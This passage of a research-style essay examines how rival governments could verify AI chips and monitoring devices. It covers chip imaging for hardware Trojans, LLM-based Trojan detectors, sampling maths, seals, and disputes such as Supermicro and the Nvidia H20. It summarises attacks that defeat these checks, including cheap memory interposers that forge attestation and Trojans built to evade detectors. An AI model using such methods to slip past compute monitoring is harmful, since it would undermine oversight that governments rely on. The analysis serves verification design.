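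They used a test chip that hides its circuit to prevent copying, by the same principle as Becker and colleagues' Trojan. The experiment therefore shows that the changes are visible in principle, but not that inspectors could find a few of them among millions of transistors on an unfamiliar chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform, dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to get. They suggest such imaging as an additional check where the need for assurance justifies the cost.

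Inspectors could reduce the cost of checking for altered doping by limiting the check to the circuits where it would do the most harm. In a monitoring device, an obvious choice is the random number generator that creates the signing key, which takes up a small part of the chip. Inspectors would probably need a second copy of the chip for this check, because etching from the back destroys the first.

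The A2 Trojan, which slowly charges a capacitor, is much harder to find by electrical testing than by imaging. It adds components, and the blue team found all 16 added cells across the four chips. An A2 trigger in space that should hold only filler would probably look like one of those added cells. If the attacker built the capacitor into the wiring layers, images of the lowest layer would show less of it. This expectation is reasonable but untested in these studies, none of which planted an analog Trojan for a blue team to find.

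### Leading-edge AI chips

Current AI chips use processes far smaller than 28 nm, and two of the main studies of AI verification reach different conclusions about inspecting them. Harack and colleagues see no non-destructive way to check a leading-edge chip. Baker and colleagues propose removing the layers of a few critical blocks and imaging them in parallel.

Both can be right, because Harack and colleagues mean a chip that must still work afterwards, whereas Baker and colleagues accept destroying some chips. IRIS could confirm the number and size of the memories in a working AI chip with an exposed back, but it doesn't refute Harack and colleagues, because a Trojan made of a few gates would be far below its resolution. Ptychography comes closer, but it requires access to a synchrotron.

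The blue team's imaging times help explain why Baker and colleagues want to inspect only some blocks. At 28 nm, the microscope took about 36 hours to cover 0.96 mm². At that rate, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image the lowest layer of an 800 mm² AI chip, but only 37 hours for a 1 mm² block. Ten microscopes could image ten such blocks in the same time, not counting preparation. Smaller features need finer images. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, so a 1 mm² block would take about six days per layer, which is still manageable.

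At Dorschel and colleagues' false-alarm rate for the 28 nm chip, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms for replaced cells, which would take roughly 1,000 hours to check at a minute each. The rate on a leading process could be much lower or higher, since neither study examined chips below 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as processes shrink, but they base this mainly on one 28 nm library.

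Choosing which blocks to image matters as much as the imaging itself. The root of trust and the circuit that controls secure boot are natural choices. But closed circuits elsewhere on the chip can undermine a sound root of trust, so inspectors would also have to include every circuit that can change what the root of trust measures or what is in memory after the measurement, and that could be a long list. Baker and colleagues' proposal is therefore more convincing for confirming that a particular security block matches its layout than for ruling out tampering across an entire AI chip.

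Either way, inspectors need a layout for comparison, and AI chip companies guard theirs closely.

### Software that searches design files

Finding a backdoor in the design itself means reading the source code, and several teams have tried to automate this with language models. PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, uses a general-purpose model to check whether a piece of Verilog code contains a Trojan, sometimes giving it a few examples first. It doesn't need a clean version of the code for comparison, and it gives an explanation that an engineer can check. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL reached up to 97% accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with the open model DeepSeek-V2. The tests used Trust-Hub and ISCAS, two long-used public collections of circuits.

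A model may do well on familiar test circuits partly because they were in its training data. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) tested for this by renaming variables and restructuring the code. On the original circuits, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every Trojan without a false alarm. After the changes, Gemini still did, but GPT-4o found only 85.7% of the Trojans. All the models also became worse at locating the malicious lines. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better.

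Detection is harder when the opponent adapts. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TrojanGYM* that up to 68.75% of Trojans designed to evade detection got past a different kind of modern detector, one that does well on the standard collections of Trojans.

Even without such an opponent, a tool with 97% accuracy could raise mostly false alarms. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set, and TechRadar doesn't report missed Trojans and false alarms separately. Suppose that both rates are 3%, and that one in every 1,000 licensed circuit blocks contains a Trojan. Among 100,000 blocks, the tool would flag 97 of the 100 with Trojans and 2,997 of the 99,900 clean ones. Engineers would have to examine about 32 flagged blocks for each Trojan they found, and the tool would miss three Trojans.

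False alarms are more likely when the tool checks a complete device. If a clean tap contains 100 blocks and the tool checks each one independently with a 3% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Inspectors would get used to explaining alarms away and might dismiss a real one.

A verifier cares most about how far it can trust a design that passes. If *p* is the probability of a Trojan before the test, *m* is the share of Trojans that the tool misses and *f* is the share of clean designs that it flags, then the probability that a design which passes still has a Trojan is:

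*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's design contains a backdoor. With *m* and *f* both at 3%, a pass reduces this to about 0.8%. But the 3% miss rate comes from public test circuits, and the rival can run the same tool itself and revise the backdoor until it passes. If *m* rises to 68.75%, the figure that Sreekumar and colleagues measured on other detectors, a pass reduces the 20% only to about 15%. If the rival can always evade the tool, a pass provides no evidence that the design is clean. The verifier can make this testing harder by using a secret detector, although each rejection would give the rival a clue about how the detector works.

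## What does a clean sample say about the device in use?

A full teardown destroys the chip, so the verifier's trust in an installed device is an inference from other copies that it took apart.

Suppose the prover delivers *N* network taps after tampering with *k* of them, and the verifier picks *n* at random to dismantle. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The verifier could draw C(*N*, *n*) different samples, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those contain only clean taps. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of catching at least one tampered tap is:

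1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

If the verifier dismantles 20 of 100 taps and the prover has tampered with ten, the verifier has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the prover has tampered with only one, the chance is 20%. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to dismantle 25 taps if ten had been tampered with, or 95 if only one had.

How much a clean result should reassure the verifier depends on how many taps it suspected the prover had altered. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that the prover altered ten taps and an 80% chance that it altered none. After 20 clean teardowns, the 20% should fall to about 2%. If the verifier had suspected only one altered tap, the 20% should fall only to about 17%.

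### Choosing the working copy by lot

If the data centre needs only one tap, the verifier can also draw the working copy at random from the 80 that remain, as in the Los Alamos procedure. The prover then succeeds only if the sample misses every tampered tap and the draw lands on one of them. With ten tampered taps, the sample misses them all about 9.5% of the time, and ten of the remaining 80 are bad:

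0.095 × 10/80 ≈ 1.2%

| Tampered taps out of 100 | Chance that 20 teardowns find at least one | Chance that all escape and one goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 60% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2% |

The prover's best choice is to alter four taps, which gives it a 2% chance of success and a 60% chance of exposure. With those odds, most governments would look for another way to cheat. Small batches protect the verifier less. With 20 taps and three teardowns, a prover that altered five would succeed about 12% of the time.

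Whether 2% is low enough is a political question. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host wants total confidence that a device won't leak the host's secrets, while the monitoring party wants only "appropriate" confidence that the device's reports are true.

The figures also depend on the examination recognising every tampered copy. If it had a 50% chance of recognising each one, the 90% in the table would drop to about 66%. Even 66% is optimistic, because the prover would probably make the same change to every copy it altered. A method that can't detect altered dopants will miss them in all 20 teardowns, so a clean result would provide no evidence against that attack.

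The choice of which devices to inspect must also be unpredictable. Inspectors who choose by instinct have habits, such as passing over the box nearest the door, and the prover's staff could learn them, so rolling dice would be safer.

### When one altered device is enough

Sampling works well when cheating requires many altered devices. Suppose a prover has 100,000 AI chips and alters 1,000 of them to run a secret training job. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. That chance depends far more on the share of chips altered than on the total number of chips, so 300 would also be enough for a million chips with 10,000 altered. The verifier would destroy the sampled chips, which would be worth $9 million at $30,000 each. Imaging them would add $30 million at NDIA's lower estimate of $100,000 per military chip, and large AI chips would probably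 cost more to image.

Harack and colleagues warn that sampling fails when a single altered device breaches the whole system. Their example is a pod, a group of closely linked AI chips that exchange data unencrypted, where one malicious chip could let an outsider read large amounts of sensitive data. If only one of the 100,000 chips is bad, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. They also note that nobody can prove that two advanced chips are identical, so finding dozens of clean chips doesn't guarantee that the next one is clean.

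Sampling therefore works better for authentication than for certification. A prover that admits 1,000 foreign sensors to its data centre has to worry about even one that contains a radio, and dismantling 50 would give it only a 5% chance of finding that one. Verifiers face the same difficulty with any device that can hide a violation by itself, such as the only tap on a data centre's outside connection.

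Designers can sometimes ensure that tampering with one device is not enough to hide a transfer. Harack and colleagues suggest recording traffic at the edge of the data centre and again at the edge of each pod, so that the prover would have to defeat at least two devices. If the two come from separate batches and the prover has at most a 2% chance of getting a tampered copy into each position, its chance of getting one into both is at most 0.04%.

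### Keeping custody of the copies

All these calculations also assume that nobody changes a device after the draw. A *chain of custody* is an unbroken record, backed by seals or surveillance, of who could have touched the device. Without that record, the prover could replace tampered taps with clean ones on the way to the verifier's laboratory.

The device in use is much harder to guard than the sample, because it stays in the prover's building. A tap in service for five years would spend about 1,800 nights there. MacArthur and colleagues call it extremely difficult for the monitoring party to keep custody of a device in that setting, and they admit that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

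In that time the prover could swap the tap for a lookalike, open it, copy its secret key or connect an extra circuit to it. AMD plans for similar dangers in its own products. According to ServeTheHome, AMD's presentation at the 2026 Hot Chips conference listed substituted devices, tapped memory connections and swapped network or accelerator cards. Copying a key may not require opening the device. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how researchers extracted the root secret of an older AMD server chip using only software.

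### Cheap circuits that defeat attestation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several physical attacks on Confidential Computing, the technology that Baker and colleagues hope could certify which code and data produced an AI model. The best-known attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit placed between a server's processor and its memory.

The 2025 Battering RAM attack used an interposer that cost less than $50. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers took part, warned that maintenance staff or a state surveillance agency could carry it out without leaving a trace.

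In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. They extracted the key that underpins attestation from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. They could use that key to sign false reports for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work without protection, and presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own.

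*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a circuit that makes a server keep reading old data as if it were new. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. Someone can fit the circuit in minutes, and it runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier devices for the same type of memory had to slow it down and were easier to notice. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports that the effect on AMD's system was more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access.

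These weaknesses come from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte with weaker protection. Intel has told them that no update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

Neither Intel nor AMD claims to stop an attacker who has physical access. For that reason, AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), offers no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since someone has to install the interposer on the machine.

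Guards are no help against the prover, which controls the software, employs the maintenance staff and has unlimited time with the machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain services now accept reports only from hardware in secure cloud sites, or plan to list individual processors they know are in safe places. Inspectors could likewise list the chips they saw installed, but those chips would still be in the prover's building, so the list would be useful only if the verifier also helped to guard them.

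### Guarding a device in service

A *seal* shows damage if someone breaks in, but it doesn't keep anyone out. It works only if an inspector later notices the damage. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. Each seal has a unique identifier, which inspectors check when they visit. A verifier could seal a tap's case, cable connectors and cabinet in the same way.

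A *tamper-evident enclosure* extends this protection to the whole device. Some designs wrap the device in a foil of fine wires that acts as a physically unclonable function. The circuit inside computes its secret key from the foil's electrical properties each time it starts. Drilling through the foil changes those properties, so the circuit can no longer produce the key.

If the function is inside a chip, the verifier can privately record how the chip responds to thousands of random inputs before it is installed. At each visit, the verifier tries a few of these inputs that it hasn't used on earlier visits, and a different chip will almost certainly give wrong responses. Researchers have trained software to predict the responses of some designs after observing enough responses, so the choice of design matters.

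Cameras and other sensors can monitor the hardware between visits. Harack and colleagues propose overlapping ordinary and infrared cameras, sound detectors, radar and accelerometers. These would detect someone handling the hardware but not what the chips compute. The choice of sensor matters to the prover because some readings can leak data. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a chip's power draw a thousand times a second can leak data even from Confidential Computing, though averaged readings would not.

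The verifier can also send *cryptographic pings*, random numbers that the device must sign with its secret key every few seconds. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so if pings came every five seconds, a five-minute installation would leave 60 unanswered. The verifier would then have to distinguish tampering from ordinary failures. If each of 10,000 devices failed once a year, about 27 would stop responding every day.

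Pings also fail if the prover has copied the key, because another machine can respond while the real one is open. To reduce this risk, Harack and colleagues propose that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors attend installation. TEE.fail suggests this isn't enough for a server, since an attacker can extract the key while the machine is in service. A tap that keeps its key and all its memory in a single chip would have no memory connection to attack.

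Of these measures, only repeat inspection can include taking a device apart again. Suppose a verifier has 100 taps in use and the prover has altered one of them. If the verifier dismantles five at random each month and replaces them from sealed stock, it will need 59 visits, or almost five years, to have a 95% chance of finding the altered tap, and will use up 295 taps.

If the prover knows when inspectors are coming, it can remove an interposer or restore the approved firmware beforehand. Wasil and colleagues therefore consider short-notice challenge inspections, like those under the chemical weapons treaty, or inspectors who stay on site permanently. Harack and colleagues would also bring inspectors back whenever the prover replaced or rearranged hardware.

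### AMD's shielded chips

Attackers can also look into a chip through its back, as Huang's infrared inspection does. In September 2026, AMD acknowledged in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* that a researcher had used light to probe the back of an older FPGA. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that he recovered part of the chip's decrypted configuration file. AMD replied that the attack needs specialised laboratory equipment and is beyond what the chip can resist. It advised customers at high risk to use enclosures or encase the board in resin.

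Later in 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR chips. According to TechRadar, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, covered with sensors, to the back of the main chip. The main chip won't start if someone tampers with this shield or removes it. AMD also advertises a "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces without explaining it. The term probably means that each shield works only with its own chip, so an attacker couldn't replace the shield with another.

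The Versal TR chips belong to the same broad family as FPGAs, so they would suit a network tap. Engineers could start work now with the standard versions, which have the same logic and fit the same circuit board. AMD expects to deliver samples of the shielded parts in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories can't test them before then. AMD says tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof, and that the protection covers only certain methods of attack. Its product page doesn't publicly link to the document that lists those methods.

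The shield has two further drawbacks for an agreement between rivals. It covers the entire back of the chip, so it would probably block an inspector's infrared camera as well as an attacker's. And a Chinese inspector would have to trust an unexplained mechanism from a US company, which breaks the Los Alamos rule against black boxes. The shield also leaves AMD's server processors exposed to interposers.

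### The charge of security theatre

Some specialists doubt that measures like these protect anything. Johnston and Warner belonged to a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that tried to defeat security devices. After studying hundreds of seals, they concluded in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) that many sealing programmes, including nuclear ones, were largely *security theatre*, meaning measures that make people feel safer while hardly hindering a determined attacker. The seals were easy to fake, the rules for using them were poor, and inspectors almost always lacked the training to spot tampering. Johnston and Warner considered an adhesive label or a simple mechanical switch about as good as no tamper detection. The Ledger wallet that Karpelès bought, with its intact shrink wrap, fits their account.

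They were just as sceptical of information barriers. They thought engineers could make such a device reliable and stop it from leaking secrets, but suspected that nobody could meet the further requirement that it convince inspectors when the inspected country builds and runs it. They thought researchers had spent too much effort on software checks and hidden switches, which were not the most likely routes of attack. Their list of measures at risk of becoming theatre included video surveillance and real-time monitoring, which would cover both cameras and pings.

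Johnston and Warner supported their view with a checklist of 25 warning signs, including great urgency, supporters who badly want the technology to work, and a lack of review by anyone with a hacker's mindset. By their count, seals typically show 16 of the signs and information barriers 17, while the rule that two people must be present for sensitive work shows only six.

The scores are weak evidence, because Johnston and Warner assigned them using their own judgement and concede that effective measures can show some of the signs too. Their experience of defeating real seals is stronger evidence. They also accept that security theatre has uses, since a weak seal gives inspectors a reason to enter a building, where they may learn more from talking to staff than from the seal. They say better seals are possible if an organisation will spend the money and admit that its current ones are bad.

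Wasil and colleagues, who favour these measures, write that no single method is foolproof and that each should cover gaps in the others. Harack and colleagues, who also favour them, write that making hardware that resists or reveals tampering is very hard if the attacker is a state. They propose giving each stream of monitoring data its own root of trust. An intruder would then have to defeat the camera, the power sensor and the network recorder at the same time, because any one of them could reveal the attempt.

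MacArthur and colleagues add a political reason for a host not to cheat. Most such agreements are reciprocal, so a host that cheats on one visit knows it will be the inspector on another. This would deter a state less if it expected to gain a decisive lead in AI before the next visit.

Johnston and Warner list heavy reliance on multiple layers among their warning signs. Their warning applies less to Harack and colleagues' combination, because deceiving a camera takes different skills from forging a signature. But the combination is still only a proposal, and nobody has shown how well it would work against a state.

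Both camps want people to attack the defences before anyone relies on them. Johnston and Warner call for repeated attempts from the earliest stage of design, with someone other than the developers making the final decision. Harack and colleagues suggest cash prizes for finding flaws, and Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one team plays the cheating state. A sealed tap would be easy to test this way. A red team could spend a month alone with 20 taps, opening and resealing them, and inspectors would then try to pick them out from 20 untouched ones. If the inspectors identified 18 of the 20 opened taps, their true detection rate could still be as low as about 70%, so a treaty organisation would want a larger trial before trusting the seals for years at a time.

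## Who may inspect, and whose findings would be believed?

Before two governments can test each other's seals or open each other's chips, they must agree on who will do the inspections and what the inspectors may see. Inspectors need the chip's layout for comparison, but the designer has spent years on it. The foundry guards its process details, and the companies' governments may regard both the layout and the process as military assets. An honest prover therefore has good reasons to refuse an inspection, which a dishonest prover can also give.

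### What disclosure would cost

A rival that saw an AI chip's layout could learn how the designer arranged the memory and the links between computing units, and use that in its own next chip. It couldn't manufacture the original chip without a factory that prints equally fine features. The designer may also lack the right to disclose everything, because it licenses parts of the chip from suppliers. Jason Oberg, a co-founder of the hardware security company Cycuity, told Semiconductor Engineering that there is little transparency about the security of licensed parts, even for the firms that build them into chips.

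The military loss could be greater, because a state's own armed forces may use the same model of chip. Inspectors who search it for a backdoor will probably also find ordinary flaws, which they could report or save for a later attack.

Baker and colleagues accept that strong checks may require large disclosures, but argue that these may do less harm than they appear to. According to press reports they cite, thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property behind the leading AI chips. AI tools could help find flaws in a disclosed design, and customers would have more confidence in the product. One specialist told them about a laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because it is easier to study and its makers tend to be more willing to fix problems.

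The argument from theft is the weakest of these. Stolen designs go out of date within a few years, and the thief may not be the state that would now receive the files. The argument from confidence is better, because suspicion can cost a chipmaker sales. When China questioned Nvidia about one of its chips in 2025, experts quoted in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) said a confirmed backdoor would be a huge blow to the company's global business. Baker and colleagues are probably right about a network tap's chip made on an old process, since there is little to steal. The maker of a new AI chip earns much of its money from being a year or two ahead, so full disclosure might cost it more than the extra confidence would earn.

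### Whose laboratory?

| Arrangement | What it needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Each side inspects in its own laboratory | Spare copies, the full layout, and a capable laboratory on each side | The designer, the foundry or their governments, by withholding the layout |
| Joint laboratory | A site, instruments and software that both sides accept | Either government, by withdrawing its staff |
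| Neutral body | A treaty, a budget, acceptable experts and strong protection against theft | Any government whose consent the treaty needs, and any firm the body can't compel |
| Disclosure of the security block only | The layout of that block, and proof that the rest of the chip uses it | The block's designer or supplier |

The monitoring party needs to trust other people's equipment least when it inspects hardware in its own laboratory, which is why the Los Alamos procedure lets it take copies away. But once a layout leaves the prover's control, the prover can't make it secret again. If each side inspects in its own laboratory, the two could also reach opposite conclusions without either having watched the other work.

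In a joint laboratory, the layout could stay on a computer in a guarded room. Inspectors from both sides would watch the imaging, run a comparison program that both sides had read, and take away only a list of differences. Escorts would follow existing practice in nuclear arms inspections, where representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors continuously, according to Baker and colleagues.

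The microscope is a bigger problem, because someone could have altered its computer to replace the image of a suspicious cell with a clean one. The two sides could test for this by secretly changing a few cells in a copy of the layout file, as Puschner and colleagues did for their blue team. If the laboratory reported no differences at those positions, its staff or its equipment would be at fault. The test would still miss software written to hide one particular cell.

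Ilhan and colleagues favour neutral authorities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools for possible uses in AI. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site, which the state submits in confidence. The AI version would list the chips, server boards and network devices in a data centre. Krawec thinks that confidentiality might make developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to compel them. A body that collected chip layouts would need at least as much power, and its archive would be an obvious target for spies.

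Britain has tried something between a joint and a neutral laboratory. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a British security official oversaw it. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the source code they read had produced the software in the equipment. The staff also found serious defects, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The centre is an encouraging precedent for access, since a foreign company let outsiders read its code for years. But in 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, citing the effect of US sanctions on the company's supply of chips.

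Limiting disclosure to the security block would protect most of the designer's secrets, since a 1 mm² block is about 0.1% of an 800 mm² AI chip. But Baker and colleagues warn that the block might be a decoy, a sound root of trust that the rest of the chip doesn't use. To rule this out, inspectors would have to follow the block's wires into circuits that the designer wants to keep secret, and agree with the designer on where to stop.

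Every arrangement gives somebody a veto, so an agreement has to define what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide, and that an agreement can make refusal a breach. Either response is fair only if the designer and the foundry consented to disclosure in advance. A foundry in a third country that has signed nothing could withhold its process details through no fault of either party to the agreement.

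### Why the examiner's interests matter

Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that someone has altered a tap, and a laboratory then reports a Trojan. The report multiplies the odds of tampering by:

P(report | altered) / P(report | clean)

If the laboratory reports 90% of real Trojans and wrongly accuses 1% of clean taps, its report of a Trojan multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability from 10% to about 91%. If the laboratory instead belongs to a rival that wants to discredit the device, it might still report 90% of real Trojans but also accuse 45% of clean taps. Its report would then only double the odds, raising the probability from 10% to about 18%, so it would be much weaker evidence even if the rival had a better microscope.

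This matters less if outsiders can check the claim themselves. Commsrisk, a website about risk in telecommunications, notes that anyone who finds a physical implant can photograph it, and that people with little training can then look for the same part. Trezor's customers did this with their wallets in 2026. Outsiders can also test a named command or specific firmware, as they could with the disputed commands in the ESP32 radio chip. A report that a device is clean is much harder for them to check, because its value depends on where the inspectors looked and what their method could detect.

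### Bloomberg and the Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards from Supermicro, a US company. Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers* repeats Bloomberg's claim that operatives had bribed or deceived officials at subcontracting factories to change the board design. According to DCD, a data-centre news site, Bloomberg also wrote that Amazon found the chips while considering buying another company, Elemental, and that Apple found one later.

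Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report in statements that Supermicro collected. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused the story with its 2016 discovery of an infected driver, a piece of software, on a single Supermicro server. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC also disputed the report. Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few sources Bloomberg had named, said that the story "doesn't make any sense", according to VICE's *The China stealth hacking report just took a major hit*. He was later one of the specialists who found Eclypsium's research credible.

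The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought such an attack was plausible but doubted it had happened. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that if spies had altered boards in large numbers, someone would have published a photograph of the chip by then.

In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a "representative sample" of its boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board described in the article and boards bought by the companies mentioned in it. But Supermicro did not name the firm in its letter, describe the methods in any detail or say how many boards were tested. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello, citing a person familiar with the work.

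Without knowing how many boards the firm examined, outsiders can't calculate how likely it was to find tampering. If spies had altered one board in 100 and the firm examined 50 at random, its sample would have had only about a 40% chance of including an altered one. Supermicro also said that, as a safeguard, no employee, team or contractor had unrestricted access to a complete board design. That is sensible protection against tampering, but an outside inspector would need the complete design.

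Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with more sources, citing 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Five of them described an FBI investigation, beginning around 2012, in which agents monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. The most specific new claim came from Mike Janke, an investor whose words the technology news site Wccftech reproduces. Janke, who did not claim to have examined the boards himself, said that two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the government and confirmed the added chips. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, found no photographs of the chips or boards in the new article, no demonstration of the attack, and no sign that anyone had shown the reporters either.

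Experts reacted very differently to the same testimony. Schneier now presented the main claims as fact in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). Matt Tait, a security researcher quoted in Fortune (2021), objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and challenged Bloomberg to publish documents if it had them.

Supermicro (2021) replied that the US government had never contacted it about the alleged investigations, and that the National Security Agency could not confirm the incident. The first point is weak evidence because agents secretly monitoring Supermicro's workers would be unlikely to tell the company. The public record therefore gives no good reason to believe the chips existed, but it doesn't rule them out. If one of Janke's two companies had been free to publish its images and let another laboratory examine a board, the dispute might have ended within weeks.

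John Hallman, who manages security products at the design-software company Siemens EDA, later told Semiconductor Engineering that there were no openly documented cases of anyone maliciously implanting an exploitable backdoor in hardware. He called this "the party line" and added that hardware companies are much more tight-lipped than software companies. He said this before the Ledger and Trezor implants came to light.

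### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

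The regulator offered little proof of its own. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and a claim it attributed to unnamed American AI experts, that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was already mature. It did not identify a circuit or command that another laboratory could test.

Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia named independent validation as part of good security but gave no test results. In July 2025, Baker and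 colleagues quoted Nvidia as saying it had no bug bounty programme, which would have paid outsiders to report flaws.

These statements could not settle the dispute, because the regulator had described a general danger and Nvidia could answer it fully only by opening the design of a chip too complex for inspectors to clear completely. Both also had a stake in the outcome, since China was trying to build its own chip industry and Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers.

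Later that August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on the customer's machines. A Chinese engineer could check that code for unwanted functions, but would learn little from it about the chips themselves.

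The functions that alarmed the regulator closely resemble the location reports and offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues propose for verification. If one government imposes these functions on exported chips, the other will regard them as a backdoor. It might accept them in a device that its own engineers had helped to design and could take apart. The American lawmakers wanted tracking in the chips, the Chinese regulator wanted proof that there was none, and neither side proposed that the two countries examine a chip together.

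### Custody, method and repetition

If an inspector had produced an altered Supermicro board, the two sides would next have argued about where it came from. A prover can always claim that the verifier planted a Trojan after taking the device away. To counter that claim, both sides could watch the inspector select the device, seal it together, record its identifying marks and photograph it before anyone opens it. They could also seal spares together and jointly open one if the prover disputes the result, although a clean spare would not prove that the first device was unaltered.

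The laboratory also has to publish enough of its method for others to judge what it could have missed. Dorschel and colleagues could improve on the blue team's results because the images were public. Publishing images of a whole AI chip would reveal much of its design, so the two sides might release only images of the area around a disputed cell and let a few approved experts see the rest. According to Hallman, the electronics industry has no process yet for giving customers access to audit data without violating the owner's rights.

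The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a good precedent for having a second laboratory repeat an analysis. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that inspectors send off site, and the inspected state may keep part of it. Unlike a liquid sample, a chip cannot be divided into equal portions. Delayering destroys it, and the next chip in the batch may be different. The second laboratory could examine the first one's original images and the remains of the chip, then delayer another copy. If the first laboratory recorded each layer before removing it, the images would at least give the second evidence from the same device.

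A second laboratory may not be able to confirm a hardware Trojan by repeating the first laboratory's behavioural test. Matthew Hicks, a co-author of the A2 study, told Semiconductor Engineering that his laboratory has Trojans whose triggers depend on small electrical differences between systems, so a sequence that sets off the Trojan in one system does nothing in another that also contains it. The second laboratory could follow the first one's instructions perfectly, see nothing and wrongly conclude that the first had made a mistake. To confirm the finding, it would have to look for the circuit itself.

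### When the result is unclear

Many findings will leave it unclear whether a device contains a Trojan. A speck of dust may hide a cell, or a chip may contain a test mode that nobody declared. Experts can also agree on what a circuit does but disagree on what to call it. Spectre and Meltdown, for example, are two flaws that came from a common way of making processors faster. Maarten Bron of the security company Riscure told Semiconductor Engineering that some people see them as unforeseen consequences of a design choice, while others insist on calling them backdoors.

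Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand a more intrusive measure for a narrow purpose, require the computers concerned to pause temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. For example, if inspectors found an undeclared cell in a tap's hashing chip, the prover might have ten days to explain it from the design files. If the explanation failed, both sides could image the same spot on three sealed spares and disclose the layout of the neighbouring circuits. The data centre would have to stop using the connection only if the cell turned out to affect the hashes.

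The two governments would have to agree on these steps and deadlines before the first inspection, while neither knows which of them will need the benefit of the doubt. Otherwise, a verifier could use trivial anomalies, such as specks of dust, to keep demanding secrets, and a prover could spend years explaining one cell. The rules should also require replacing the tap with a spare from sealed stock during an investigation, because leaving it in service might let a violation continue and switching it off would leave the connection unmonitored.

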